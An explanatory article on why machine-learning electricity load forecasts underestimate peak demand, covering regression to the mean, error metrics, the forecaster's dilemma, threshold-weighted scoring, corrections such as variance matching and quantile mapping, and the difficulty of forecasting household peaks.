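# Why machine-learning load forecasts underestimate peak demand

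## Electricity load, its peaks, and how forecasts are trained and scored

Load is the electrical power that users draw at a given moment, usually measured in megawatts (MW). For a single building, it can also mean the cooling the building needs. Grid operators, utilities and building managers use machine-learning models to forecast load. The forecasts are close on most days but often too low on the days and hours when load is highest. Part of this shortfall comes from forecasting an average under uncertainty and would remain even in a perfect model. The rest comes from how people train the models, the small number of extreme days on record, or weather outside the training data.

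### Load and its peaks

In January 2026, load in New England ranged from 10,808 MW, at 4 a.m. on a Saturday, to 20,221 MW, in the early afternoon of 25 January, according to ISO New England (2026), the region's grid operator. Peak load is the highest load in a stated period, so the peak for the month was 20,221 MW. Operators smooth out short fluctuations before they identify a peak. For example, NYISO (2026), the operator in New York, averages load over one hour.

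Weather drives most peaks. Air conditioners use more power as the temperature rises and electric heaters use more as it falls, so load is lowest in mild weather. PJM (2023), which runs the grid for 13 US states and the District of Columbia, measured how load changed with temperature during weekday daytime hours over a year. Load changed by about 400 MW per degree Fahrenheit where it was least sensitive to temperature, and by about 2,600 MW per degree on hot days. A temperature forecast two degrees too low would therefore lower the load forecast by about 5,200 MW on a hot day, compared with 800 MW where load is least sensitive.

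Temperature forecasts seem to understate extremes. In a March presentation, ISO New England (2026) warned that weather forecasts are likely to be too low for high heat and too high for severe cold. Either error makes the load forecast too low, even if the load model itself is accurate.

PJM's demand reached an all-time record of an estimated 168,158 MW during a heat wave on 2 July 2026 (Micek 2026). Demand also peaks in cold weather, and PJM's *Load Forecasting* dates the winter record to 22 January 2025. Rooftop solar panels reduce what homes take from the grid in the middle of the day, which has moved New England's summer peak from mid-afternoon to about 5 or 6 p.m., according to ISO New England's *New England power system prepared for summer heat* (2026). In training data from older summers, the peak therefore comes earlier in the day than it does now.

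*Machine learning in peak demand forecasting*, a review of 186 studies by Dai, Meng and colleagues, treats peaks as a separate problem from ordinary load because they are rare and extreme. In an earlier review, Dai, Meng and colleagues (2021) noted that a year of hourly data contains 8,760 loads but only 365 daily peaks, few of which fall in severe heat or cold.

### What a day-ahead forecast is for

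Many power stations need hours to start, so operators decide a day ahead which ones will run, a step called unit commitment. PJM (2025) describes a daily commitment run between 14:30 and 15:30 that uses the load forecast from 14:00. That forecast is made 28 hours before an 18:00 peak the next day.

The same forecast helps operators set reserves, the spare capacity they hold in case load is higher than expected or a generator fails. PJM's staff also use it when deciding whether a generator or a transmission line can go out of service for maintenance, since the lines that stay in service must carry more power and can overheat if load exceeds the forecast.

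The forecast horizon depends on the decision being made. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) pairs one-hour forecasts with real-time dispatch and 12- to 24-hour forecasts with the day-ahead market. Planners use forecasts for months ahead to plan maintenance and forecasts for years ahead to decide how many plants and lines to build.

Load forecasts that are too high and too low by the same amount have different costs. Hobbs (1999), in *Analysis of the value for unit commitment of improved load forecasts*, simulated commitment decisions using error patterns from real users of a neural-network forecaster. Forecasts that were too high wasted money on start-up and fixed costs for surplus plants, while forecasts that were too low forced utilities to buy expensive peaking or spot-market power. When the average percentage error was 3 to 5%, cutting it by one percentage point lowered variable generation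 costs by roughly 0.1 to 0.3%.

Those sums are modest compared with the losses when reserves run out and the operator has to cut customers off. Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) used a customer survey in Texas to estimate that electricity people want but cannot get is worth about $35,000 per megawatt-hour. That is about 70 times the $479 per megawatt-hour that day-ahead power reached at PJM's western trading hub in the July 2026 heat wave.

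Forecasting too high a peak is the cheaper and more ordinary mistake. In its July 2026 operations report, ISO New England (2026) describes a day that began with an expected peak of 21,500 MW and a projected surplus of only 65 MW. Before noon, several generators failed, and hotter, more humid weather led forecasters to raise the expected peak to 22,150 MW. The operator started two more generators. Load then peaked at 21,145 MW, about 1,000 MW below the revised forecast, so the region may have paid for capacity it did not need.

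Given this difference in costs, it makes sense to err high, and some operators do so on purpose. *Application-Driven Learning* (Dias Garcia, Street and colleagues, 2021) quotes an annual report on the California market that describes "routine upward biasing" of the hour-ahead and 15-minute load forecasts. The usual training and scoring formulas don't include this preference for high forecasts.

### How a model learns from past load

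A load model uses recent load, the calendar and a weather forecast, all of which are available when the forecast is due. Covariates are the inputs other than past load. McMenamin and Monforte (1998), in *Short Term Energy Forecasting with Neural Networks*, give a typical set of inputs: load at certain hours of the previous day, daily high and low temperature, humidity, cloud, wind, season and day of the week. These inputs interact. An extra degree has a different effect on load on a weekday than on a Sunday, and the previous day's load is a poorer guide on a Monday because the previous day was part of the weekend.

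Four families of model are most common in load forecasting. Linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. A neural network passes weighted sums of the inputs through layers of simple nonlinear functions, so the effect of one input can vary with its own value and with the other inputs. Boosted trees add together the predictions of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. A time-series foundation model is a large network pretrained on many series from many fields, which a forecaster can apply to a new series with little or no further training.

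Training a neural network begins with random parameter values. The training program predicts the load for each past occasion, compares the prediction with the actual load, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the sum of the squared errors. It repeats this until the sum stops falling. Because the program minimizes squared error, the model learns to estimate the average load for a given set of inputs.

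Utilities were using neural networks to forecast day-ahead load by the 1990s. The Electric Power Research Institute's report *Hourly load forecasting using artificial neural networks* describes a program called ANNSTLF that twenty utilities used, with errors of 2 to 4% at one to seven days ahead. *ANNSTLF* (Khotanzad, Afkhami-Rohani and Maratukulam, 1998) reports 35 utilities using it in the United States and Canada. Australia's market operator was still using a neural network designed in 1997 to forecast demand five minutes ahead when Hagenbuchner and Tsoi (2016) examined it in *Evaluation of Neural Network Models*. They found its predictions reasonable in normal conditions but judged it unable to deal with spikes.

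McMenamin and Monforte compared a neural network with a careful linear regression on one year of load data from a utility in the American Southwest. For load at 3 p.m., the regression had an average error of 1.90% and the network 1.71%. Both models had their largest errors on the same days. This result covers only one utility and one hour of the day, but it suggests that these errors came from something the models shared, such as their inputs or training target, and that a more flexible equation would not fix them.

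Average errors today are still a few percent. In *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026) tested eight models on day-ahead load from three North American grids. The best was Chronos-2, a foundation model given extra training on each grid, with errors between 2.55% and 3.23% when it had no information about the next day's weather. On data from an unnamed utility, perfect knowledge of the next day's temperature cut Chronos-2's error from 2.69% to 1.99%. Adding noise as large as the errors of a simple statistical temperature model erased most of that gain, raising the error to 2.58%. That noise averaged zero, whereas the skew that ISO New England reports in extreme weather would also push forecasts consistently downward at the peaks.

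### Four measures of a miss

Write y for the actual load and ŷ for the forecast. The common measures are then:

- Squared error: (y − ŷ)².
- Absolute error: |y − ŷ|, the size of the miss regardless of direction. Its average over many forecasts is the mean absolute error, or MAE.
- Root mean squared error, or RMSE: the square root of the average squared error, which turns the result back into megawatts.
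- Mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE: the average of |y − ŷ| / y, times 100%. It is the usual accuracy score in load forecasting.

Which forecast scores best depends on the error measure. Suppose a small building's load at 5 p.m. tomorrow is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9 kilowatts (kW), and the forecaster must give one number. The mean is 5 kW and the median, the middle value, is 4 kW.

| Forecast | Average squared error | Average absolute error | MAPE |
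|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kW (mean) | 8.7 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 4 kW (median) | 9.7 | 2.3 | 52% |
| 2 kW (lowest value) | 17.7 | 3.0 | 43% |

Squared error is smallest at the mean, where the misses above and below add up to zero. Absolute error is smallest at the median, because raising the forecast by a small step adds that step to the miss for every outcome below it and subtracts the same step for every outcome above it. These changes balance when half the outcomes lie on each side. MAPE divides each miss by the load that occurred, which shrinks the misses on high outcomes. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) showed that the best forecast under this measure is also a median, but with each outcome y weighted by 1/y. For the outcomes here, 2, 4 and 9 kW, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/9. The lowest outcome has more than half of the total weight, so the forecast with the lowest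 MAPE is 2 kW.

Gneiting also ran a simulation in which one forecaster knew the process behind a volatile daily asset price and always gave its true mean, while another gave 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 forecasts, the constant 0.05 had a slightly lower average absolute error than the true mean and a far lower percentage error. Load on a large grid is much less skewed than those prices, so its mean and median are usually close, but they can be far apart for a single home or a small building.

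Forecasters often train on one measure and report another. Kaljevic and colleagues trained four of their models from scratch on squared error, which steers a model toward predicting the mean. They then ranked all eight models by MAE and MAPE, under which a forecast below the mean can score better. None of these measures penalizes an underforecast more than an overforecast of the same size at the same actual load, although the consequences differ. A forecaster who wants protection against high load can instead have the model predict a quantile, a value that load should stay below with a stated probability.

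### Accurate over the year, short at the top

PJM aims to keep its forecasts within 3% of actual load, which was about 5,000 MW at the record load of July 2026. Its monthly figures show that the error at peak hours can differ from the error over all hours. In June 2026, the average error was 1.63% over all hours and 2.09% at peak hours (Smith and Kimmel, 2026, *System Operations Report*). In July, it was 1.60% and 1.77% (Smoker and Kimmel, 2026, *System Operations Report*). In mild April, the error was lower at peak hours, at 1.33% compared with 1.44% over all hours (Smith and Kimmel, 2026, *System Operations Report* for April). These averages measure the size of the errors but not whether the forecasts were too high or too low. Peak forecasts can also be too high, as when PJM overestimated load in the winter storm of late January 2026, according to RTO Insider's *load forecast error* page.

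A yearly average can hide much more than this. Take an invented grid whose daily peak is 100,000 MW on 360 days and 150,000 MW on the five hottest. On the ordinary days the forecast misses by 1,500 MW, or 1.5%, and is too high on 205 of them and too low on 155. On the five hottest days it is 15,000 MW too low, which is 10% and could be enough to exhaust the reserves. The MAPE for the year is 1.62%. It would have been 1.50% if the forecast had missed by 1.5% every day, so the five worst days add only about 0.1 percentage points. RMSE rises more, from about 1,500 MW without the five large misses to 2,300 MW with them, but it does not show when the misses happened. The errors average zero over the year, because the net excess on ordinary days cancels the shortfall on the hot ones.

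Such a forecast is biased on hot days, and a better model would correct it, so a stricter definition of "unbiased" is useful. Under this definition, a forecast is unbiased if its errors average zero across all the occasions on which it gave the same value. For example, whenever it gives 150,000 MW, actual load averages 150,000 MW. The forecast for the invented grid fails this test if it is always 135,000 MW on the hottest days and never 135,000 MW at any other time.

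A forecast can pass the stricter test and still be too low when load is highest. The 5 kW forecast for the small building passes it. The forecast is 3 kW too high when load is 2 kW, 1 kW too high when load is 4 kW, and 4 kW too low when load is 9 kW. These errors average to zero, and no other single number has a lower average squared error. But if we pick out the occasions of highest load afterwards, the forecast is 4 kW too low on every one of them, which is an example of regression to the mean.

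## A worked example: why an unbiased forecast falls short on the highest days

Regression to the mean works the same way on a grid as it did in the small building, although a grid's daily peak can take any value over a wide range, not just one of three, and the forecast changes from day to day. In this example, an invented grid has daily peaks that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 gigawatts (GW) and a standard deviation of 10 GW. About two-thirds of the peaks lie between 90 and 110 GW, and load reaches 120 GW on about eight days a year.

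Each afternoon, a forecaster predicts the next day's peak from the weather forecast, the calendar and recent load. The forecast is the conditional mean, the average of the peaks that could follow given that information. It explains 90% of the variance in the peaks. The forecast misses by about 2.5 GW on average, or 2.5% of a typical peak, which is close to the best day-ahead errors that Kaljevic and colleagues measured on real grids.

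### Why forecasts vary less than load

Write Y for the actual peak, X for everything the forecaster has to go on, and F for the forecast. The forecast is E[Y|X], the average of Y given X. Actual load equals the forecast plus an error:

Y = F + e

For any given X, the error averages zero, because F is the average of Y for that X. The error is therefore uncorrelated with the forecast. The variance of a sum of two uncorrelated quantities is the sum of their variances, so Var(Y) = Var(F) + Var(e). Written out in full, this is the law of total variance:

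Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|X]) + E[Var(Y|X)]

Here Var(E[Y|X]) is the variance of the forecasts, and E[Var(Y|X)] is the variance in load that the inputs don't explain, averaged over all days. For the invented grid, the equation is 100 = 90 + 10. The forecasts have a standard deviation of √90, or 9.49 GW, compared with 10 GW for actual load. The errors have a standard deviation of √10, or 3.16 GW, which is also the RMSE.

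Unless the inputs determine load completely, they leave some of its variance unexplained, so the forecasts must vary less than the loads. High forecasts are therefore rarer than high loads. On this grid, load reaches 120 GW on 8.3 days in an average year, while the forecast reaches that level on only 6.4.

### Sorting days by load and by forecast

Suppose the errors also follow a normal distribution. The average forecast on days with a given load y then lies on a straight line, whose slope is the covariance of F and Y divided by the variance of Y. Because the error is uncorrelated with the forecast, that covariance is just Var(F), and the slope is 90/100:

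E[F | Y = y] = 100 + 0.9 × (y − 100)

On days when load reached 120 GW, the forecast averaged 118 GW. This 2 GW gap is the observed-peak shortfall, the average amount by which forecasts fall below actual load on days selected because load was high. But on days when the forecast was 118 GW, load also averaged 118 GW, so an operator who received that forecast had no reason to raise it.

Both averages can hold because forecasts closer to the mean are more common. A load of 120 GW can follow a forecast of 118 GW that was 2 GW too low or a forecast of 122 GW that was 2 GW too high. These errors are equally likely, but forecasts of 118 GW are about 2.4 times as common as forecasts of 122 GW. On most days when load is 120 GW, it is therefore above the forecast. The reverse happens on the days with the lowest load, so when load is 80 GW the forecast averages 82 GW.

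The same thing happens across all days with a load of at least 120 GW. Load on those days averages 123.7 GW and the forecast averages 121.4 GW, a shortfall of 2.4 GW when calculated from unrounded figures. On all days with a forecast of at least 120 GW, load and forecast both average 123.4 GW.

Now give the forecaster poorer information, so that the forecast explains only 60% of the variance. When load is 120 GW, the forecast averages 112 GW. When the forecast is 112 GW, load again averages 112 GW. The forecast is still unbiased, but the observed-peak shortfall is now 8 GW, and forecasts of 120 GW or more come up on fewer than two days a year. In general, the shortfall on days with load y is

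(1 − R²) × (y − mean load)

where R² is the share of variance that the forecast explains. Only better information, such as a more accurate temperature forecast, can reduce this shortfall without making the forecasts less accurate in some other way.

The same pattern appears in astronomy. *Predicting the global far-infrared SED of galaxies via machine learning techniques* (2019) describes a neural network that predicts how brightly galaxies shine at infrared wavelengths. Its average error was close to zero, but it underestimated the largest values and overestimated the smallest. The paper attributes this to regression to the mean, because each galaxy's brightness depends partly on factors missing from the inputs, such as the arrangement of its stars and dust.

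### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasts by how they did on the hottest days can favor a very bad forecast over the best possible one, as Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) showed in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. They simulated 10,000 outcomes with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best possible forecast explained a third of the variance. They compared it with a constant forecast of 0 and an "extremist" forecast that always added 2.5 to the best forecast.

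| Forecast | Average squared error, all outcomes | Average squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist forecast was about ten times worse overall, but it was the best on the highest outcomes. The dilemma is therefore that a forecaster judged only after disasters does well to predict disaster every time.

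The problem is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made the outcomes more predictable, the best forecast eventually performed better on the extremes as well. On the invented grid, where the forecast explains 90% of the variance, an extremist would have to exaggerate less. Adding 2.4 GW to every forecast cuts the RMSE on days at or above 120 GW from 3.84 to 3.02 GW but raises the RMSE over the whole year from 3.16 to 3.97 GW.

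If squared error counts only when load exceeds 120 GW, the best forecast is the average of the possible loads above 120 GW. On a day with a conditional mean of 118 GW, that average is 121.9 GW, which exaggerates the mean by 3.9 GW. On an ordinary day with a conditional mean of 100 GW, the best forecast is still 120.5 GW, because the error doesn't count if load turns out to be 100 GW.

A similar effect has confused the debate over AI weather models. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them with HRES, the physics-based model of the European weather centre ECMWF, on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. Developers usually train AI weather models on squared or absolute error, which pulls the predictions toward a mean or median, whereas HRES simulates one possible course of the weather. HRES predicted 1.52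 times as many heat records as occurred, and the AI model Aurora predicted 0.38 times as many. HRES missed 47% of the heat records and Aurora missed 73%, but 65% of the heat records HRES predicted never happened, compared with 29% for Aurora.

When Biegert and colleagues scored only the occasions on which a record was broken, HRES generally had the lowest squared error. Aurora generally did best on a score that also counted false alarms. The result matters for load forecasting, where it is common to report that a model "misses the peaks" after looking only at the observed peaks, a check that every imperfect conditional mean would fail.

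### Scoring high-load days fairly

The simplest alternative is to choose the days by their forecasts. Lerch and colleagues recommend this because an unbiased forecast passes the check. On the invented grid, the average load equals the average forecast across days with a forecast of at least 120 GW. This method works well for checking a single model.

It works less well when two forecasters compete and can influence which days count. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency testing whether an expensive system, B, beats a cheaper one, A, at forecasting rain of at least 20 mm an hour. If the agency counts the hours when either forecast reaches 20 mm, B's developers can raise a forecast to 20 mm whenever they expect that value to beat A's forecast. If it counts only the hours when A's forecast reaches 20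 mm, A's developers can prevent any comparison by keeping every forecast just below 20 mm.

Taggart's solution is to keep all the days but split the squared error into a part for values below a threshold and a part for values above it. For a threshold a, a forecast x and an outcome y, the upper part is

S(x, y) = (y − a)₊² − (x − a)₊² − 2(y − x)(x − a)₊

where (z)₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 120 GW, a day on which both forecast and load are below 120 GW scores 0. If both are above it, the score is the ordinary squared error. A forecast of 118 GW followed by a load of 122 GW scores 4, and a forecast of 122 GW followed by a load of 118 GW scores 12.

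The conditional mean minimizes the expected value of this threshold-weighted score, so inflating the forecast no longer improves the expected score. On the invented grid, the unbiased forecast scores 0.20 on average. Adding 2.4 GW to every forecast, which looked like an improvement on the high-load days, raises the average to 0.35.

However, Biegert and colleagues point out that the score penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss when the forecast and outcome are equally far on either side of the threshold. Grid operators would want misses penalized more heavily, because shortages cost a grid much more than surpluses. The score is useful for checking whether a forecast is a good estimate of the mean at high loads. A quantile forecast needs a different score, which Taggart also splits by threshold.

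It is also unclear how much extra evidence weighted scores provide. In one simulation in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022), tests with weighted scores generally identified the better forecast of the upper tail more often as the threshold rose, while tests with unweighted scores did so only about 2.5% of the time. But Lerch and colleagues found no general advantage for weighted scores in simulations where one of the competing forecasts was exactly right. About eight days a year reach 120 GW, so a single year of data would rarely show which of two similar forecasts is better, whichever score is used.

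### The highest hourly forecast and the expected peak

So far, the forecaster has predicted the daily peak directly. A common shortcut is to forecast each hour and use the highest value as the peak forecast. This produces a separate shortfall, even if every hourly forecast is a perfect conditional mean.

Let Y_h be the load in hour h and M the highest hourly load of the day. M is at least as large as Y_h in every hour, so its average is at least as large as the average of Y_h in every hour. That includes the hour with the highest average. Therefore

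E[M] ≥ max over h of E[Y_h]

Suppose that four afternoon hours each have a mean load of 100 GW, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 3 GW. An unbiased forecast is 100 GW for each hour, so the forecast peak is also 100 GW. But at least one of the four hours will usually exceed its mean, and the highest of the four is on average 1.03 standard deviations above it. The expected peak is therefore about 103.1 GW. The forecast peak is 3.1 GW too low on average across all such days, including those when load turned out to be low.

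The gap is smaller if the hourly errors move together, as they probably do on a hot day, when a temperature forecast that is too low affects the whole afternoon. With a correlation of 0.75 between every pair of hours, the expected peak falls to 101.5 GW. If the errors are identical in all four hours, the gap disappears. It also nearly disappears if one hour's expected load is well above the rest. For two hours with means of 100 and 90 GW and independent errors of the same size as before, the expected peak is 100.01 GW. The gap therefore matters most when any of several hours could be the peak, as in a single home whose occupants have irregular habits.

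Unlike regression to the mean, this shortfall has a simple remedy, forecasting the maximum itself. Yu and Tang (2025), in *Prediction of the Conditional Probability Densities of Time Interval Extrema*, do this with a generalized extreme value distribution, a family of curves that describes the largest of many observations. The curve's location, width and shape change with the weather and the calendar. In a case study of day-ahead scheduling, their method met the same risk requirement as the usual industry approach with 38% less committed capacity over the year. The reduction comes from modeling the whole range of possible peaks as well as from closing the gap between the two averages.

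A forecaster can also combine hourly and peak forecasts. *Probabilistic load forecasting for the low voltage network* (Gilbert, Browell and Stephen, 2022) does this for an imaginary local network built from the data of 742 London smart meters. It forecasts one probability distribution for load in each half-hour and another for the daily peak, then takes a weighted average of the two, with more weight on the peak distribution in half-hours when the peak is more likely to occur.

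For groups of homes, the detailed half-hourly model was about 10% better than a simple benchmark over all half-hours. At the half-hours when the daily peak occurred, it was no better than the benchmark, while the combined forecast was about 10% better. Because this comparison selects half-hours by outcome, a forecast could do well in it by being too high, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. But the combined forecast was also at least as good as the detailed model over all half-hours, so this is an unlikely explanation for its better results at the peak.

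### Stretching forecasts after the fact

If forecasts cover only 90% of the distance from the mean to the actual load, an obvious correction is to divide that distance by 0.9:

G = 100 + (F − 100) / 0.9

The correction raises a forecast of 118 GW to 120 GW. On days when load is 120 GW, the corrected forecast averages 120 GW, so the shortfall at observed peaks disappears. But load still averages 118 GW on the days when the original forecast was 118 GW, so the corrected forecast for those days is 2 GW too high on average.

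The correction also makes the forecast less accurate overall. It moves each forecast by (F − 100)/9, which adds 90/81, or 1.11, to the error variance of 10 and raises the RMSE from 3.16 to 3.33 GW.

A milder version, variance matching, stretches the forecasts just enough that they vary as much as actual load. Here that means multiplying each forecast's distance from the mean by 10/9.49, or 1.054.

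| Forecast | Standard deviation (GW) | Average forecast when load is 120 GW | Average load when forecast is 120 GW | RMSE (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional mean | 9.49 | 118 | 120 | 3.16 |
| Variance matching | 10.00 | 119 | 119 | 3.20 |
| Stretched by 1/0.9 | 10.54 | 120 | 118 | 3.33 |

Only a perfect forecast could have 120 GW in both middle columns. The trade-off is much worse when the original forecast is weak. If it explains only 60% of the variance, removing the shortfall means stretching the forecast by 1/0.6. Load then averages 112 GW on days when the corrected forecast is 120 GW. The corrected forecast reaches 120 GW on 22 days a year, while actual load does so on eight, and the RMSE rises from 6.32 to 8.16 GW.

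An operator might accept some false alarms to avoid a shortage, but stretching the forecasts is a crude way to do this. It lowers the forecasts on days below the mean, and the amount it adds on high days depends on how predictable load is, not on how harmful a shortage would be. The operator of the invented grid could instead add 5.2 GW to every conditional mean, which would give a 95% chance of covering the peak.

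*Calorimetric Measurement of Multi-TeV Muons via Deep Regression* (2021) used a similar correction for a neural network that measured the energy of subatomic particles and gave values that were too low at high energies. The researchers grouped particles by their true energy, fitted a line to the average prediction in each group, and used the line to correct the predictions. This is essentially the stretch by 1/0.9. It suits an instrument better than a load forecast, because an instrument should read correctly at each energy even if the next experiment has a different mix of particles. A load forecaster has a good idea of how common 120 GW days are, and the correction would discard that information.

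*A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction* (2024) builds the correction into training, with constraints that stop predictions from clustering around the mean. The models estimate a person's age from brain images. The constraints removed the bias, but mean squared error was generally higher than with standard models, as the arithmetic for the grid would suggest. The paper treats the whole pull toward the mean as a flaw. That seems too harsh, since some of the pull makes the predictions accurate. However, these models also shrink their coefficients on purpose, which can bring predictions closer to the mean than they should be.

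### Quantile mapping

Quantile mapping is a more flexible relative of variance matching. It replaces each forecast with the observed value that has the same rank. *Parametric post-processing of dual-resolution precipitation forecasts* (2022) gives the formula as

f̃ = F_o⁻¹(F_f(f))

where F_f(f) is the share of past forecasts at or below f, and F_o⁻¹ turns that share back into a value using past observations. If 97% of past forecasts were at or below today's forecast, the corrected forecast is the load that 97% of past loads did not exceed. When forecasts and loads both follow normal distributions with the same mean, as on the invented grid, the result is identical to variance matching, and a forecast of 119 GW becomes 120 GW.

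Kabir, Srikrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the multi-scale and multi-resource impacts*, needed 40 years of hourly electricity load for New York State's 11 zones but had actual data only for 2005 to 2019. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on those years and used it to estimate load for 1980 to 2004 from temperature and the calendar. To keep the estimates from varying too little, they compared predicted and actual load at 201 percentiles, half a point apart, and mapped each estimate to the actual load at the same percentile.

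Quantile mapping suited Kabir and colleagues' purpose, which was to simulate how a future grid would cope over many years. For that, high loads had to occur about as often as they really do, and this mattered more than having the best possible estimate for a particular afternoon in 1987. A day-ahead forecaster cares more about the accuracy of each estimate than about matching how often high loads occur.

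*Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa* (2025) illustrates the problem with using the method for individual forecasts. If rain of about 4 mm an hour is as rare in the forecasts as rain of 6 mm an hour is in the measurements, the method changes every forecast of 4 mm to 6 mm. But a range of rainfall amounts can follow a forecast of 4 mm, and matching ranks does not narrow that range.

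The method is also weakest for the highest values, where past data are scarce. *Statistical Downscaling of Daily Precipitation from ERA5 Atmospheric Fields to IMERG* (2026), a study of rainfall in West Africa, mapped forecasts up to the 99th percentile and replaced anything higher with the observed 99th percentile. Extending the correction upward with a constant ratio did worse on every score in the study's cross-validation. The same cap on the invented grid would hold every forecast at or below 123.3 GW, although load on the highest 1% of days averages 126.7 GW. Forecasts would again be too low on the three or four days a year when a shortage is most likely.

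### Testing for a model fault

Suppose a second model on the same grid has the same inputs but places every forecast 10% too close to the mean. On days when it forecasts 118 GW, load averages 120 GW. On days when load is actually 120 GW, its forecasts average 116.2 GW, which is 3.8 GW too low. An operator who looks only at high-load days cannot tell how much of this shortfall comes from a flaw in the model.

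To find out, the operator should compare average load with average forecast on the days with the highest forecasts, using only days outside the training data. If the averages agree, the shortfall on observed peak days is regression to the mean. If load is consistently higher, the model is forecasting too low. Fitting a line to load against forecast extends the check to the whole range of forecasts. The slope is 1 for the conditional mean, 1.11 for the faulty model and 0.9 for the stretched forecast.

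The squared correlation between forecast and load is 0.9 for both the faulty forecasts and the good ones. By the shortfall formula, regression to the mean therefore accounts for (1 − 0.9) × 20, or 2 GW, of the shortfall at 120 GW. The other 1.8 GW comes from the fault in the model and can be fixed.

Biegert and colleagues use a more general version of this test, which splits the average score into three parts:

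average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

For squared error, uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes. Discrimination is how much the forecasts would reduce that variance after the best recalibration, and miscalibration is the error that recalibration would remove. Recalibration fits a curve of outcomes against forecasts that cannot slope downward. On the invented grid, the good forecast scores 100 − 90 + 0 = 10 and the faulty one 100 − 90 + 0.9 = 10.9. The faulty model has as much information about the next day's load, and stretching its forecasts by 1/0.9 turns them into the conditional mean, cutting the RMSE from 3.30 to 3.16 GW. The same stretch made the good forecast worse, so forecasts have to be tested before they are corrected.

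A model's forecasts can also be too high or too low by a constant amount. Igel and Oehmcke (2022), in *Remember to correct the bias when using deep learning for regression!*, point out that a neural network's errors on its own training data need not add up to zero if training stops after a fixed time or when results on held-out data are best. They recommend routinely adjusting the model's constant term after training. This shifts every forecast by the same amount, so it does not exaggerate the differences between days.

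Sorting days by forecast can still miss errors that cancel out. Among days with a forecast of 118 GW, a model might be 3 GW too low on hot days and 3 GW too high on an equal number of cold days. The operator should therefore repeat the comparison within groups it can identify in advance, such as hot days, cold days and holidays. If the peak forecast is the highest of the hourly forecasts, the operator should also check the hourly forecasts separately, because peak load can average more than the peak forecast even when every hourly forecast is unbiased.

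The main difficulty is that there are few high days. The faulty model forecasts 118 GW or more about six times a year, and load on those days averages 2.3 GW above the forecast. With six days, chance typically moves the average error by about 1.3 GW, so one year of data would not be convincing. Five years would reduce that to about 0.6 GW, or somewhat more in practice, because days in the same heat wave tend to have similar errors. For weather more extreme than anything on record, there are no past days to check the forecast against.

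## Household load: peaks whose timing cannot be predicted

Forecasters often know roughly how high a single home's peak will be but not when it will come. An oven or an electric shower draws about the same power every time, but the timing depends on when someone switches it on. A forecast can therefore miss the peak even if the forecaster knows its size exactly. On a large grid, forecasters usually know the rough timing of the peak but not its height.

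Haben, in *Why developing household level energy forecasts is difficult*, imagines someone who lives alone and keeps the same routine every weekday, except that on one random day a week they oversleep and do everything an hour late. A forecast based on the usual routine is excellent for four weekdays out of five. On the fifth, it misses the evening peak and predicts one an hour earlier that doesn't happen. Standard error measures penalize both mistakes, which forecasters call the double penalty. Weather forecasters face the same problem when they predict the right amount of rain in the wrong place. A flat forecast would be penalized only once, for missing the peak.

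### A spike in one of four half-hours

Suppose a home will draw 3 kW in one of the four half-hours between 5 and 7 p.m., each equally likely, and nothing in the other three. The forecaster could predict a 3 kW spike in the second half-hour, 0.75 kW in all four, or zero throughout.

The spike forecast is exactly right a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is 3 kW too low in one half-hour and 3 kW too high in another, so its squared errors add up to 18. Its expected total is 0.75 × 18 = 13.5. The plateau forecast is always 2.25 kW too low in one half-hour and 0.75 kW too high in the other three, so its squared errors always add up to 6.75.

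| Forecast | Expected total squared error | Expected total absolute error | Highest value forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike in one half-hour | 13.5 | 4.5 | 3 kW |
| Plateau of 0.75 kW | 6.75 | 4.5 | 0.75 kW |
| Zero | 9 | 3 | 0 kW |

The 0.75 kW plateau minimizes expected squared error because it matches the mean load in each half-hour. A forecast of zero minimizes expected absolute error because zero is the median. Neither forecast shows the 3 kW peak, although it is certain to happen. The plateau is 75% below that peak, an extreme case of the gap between the highest average load and the average maximum load.

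Somewhat better information about timing may not help. Under absolute error, predicting the spike in a given half-hour reduces the expected error only if that half-hour has more than a 50% chance of containing it. Under squared error, the best forecast rises gradually with that chance, so the best forecast for a half-hour with a 60% chance is 1.8 kW.

### When a flat line beats a realistic forecast

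Haben, Ward and colleagues (2014), in *A new error measure for forecasts*, an early study of this problem in household load, measured how often a flat forecast wins in real homes. They used half-hourly smart-meter readings from a British trial run by the energy company Scottish and Southern Energy. For each of 600 homes, they had ten weeks of data and forecast each day of the tenth week from midnight. They compared three simple methods:

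- The flat forecast gives the average load of the previous seven days for every half-hour.
- The last-week forecast copies the load from the same day a week earlier.
- The averaged-adjustment forecast starts with the median load in each half-hour on the same weekday in past weeks. It then shifts the values in each past week slightly to line up with that profile before averaging them in, so that a peak that moves around does not disappear in the average.

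To make missed peaks count more, Haben and colleagues raised each error to the fourth power, added up the results and took the fourth root. In the example above, this would raise the best plateau from 0.75 to about 1.2 kW, which is still far below 3 kW.

Even with this extra weight on large errors, the flat forecast did at least as well as the averaged adjustment in 240 of the 600 homes, and at least as well as the last-week forecast in 495. Yet a flat forecast is useless for deciding when to charge a battery, because it doesn't show when the home will need power. Among three homes that Haben and colleagues examined in detail, the flat forecast lost in the home with one or two regular peaks a day and won in the two with irregular peaks.

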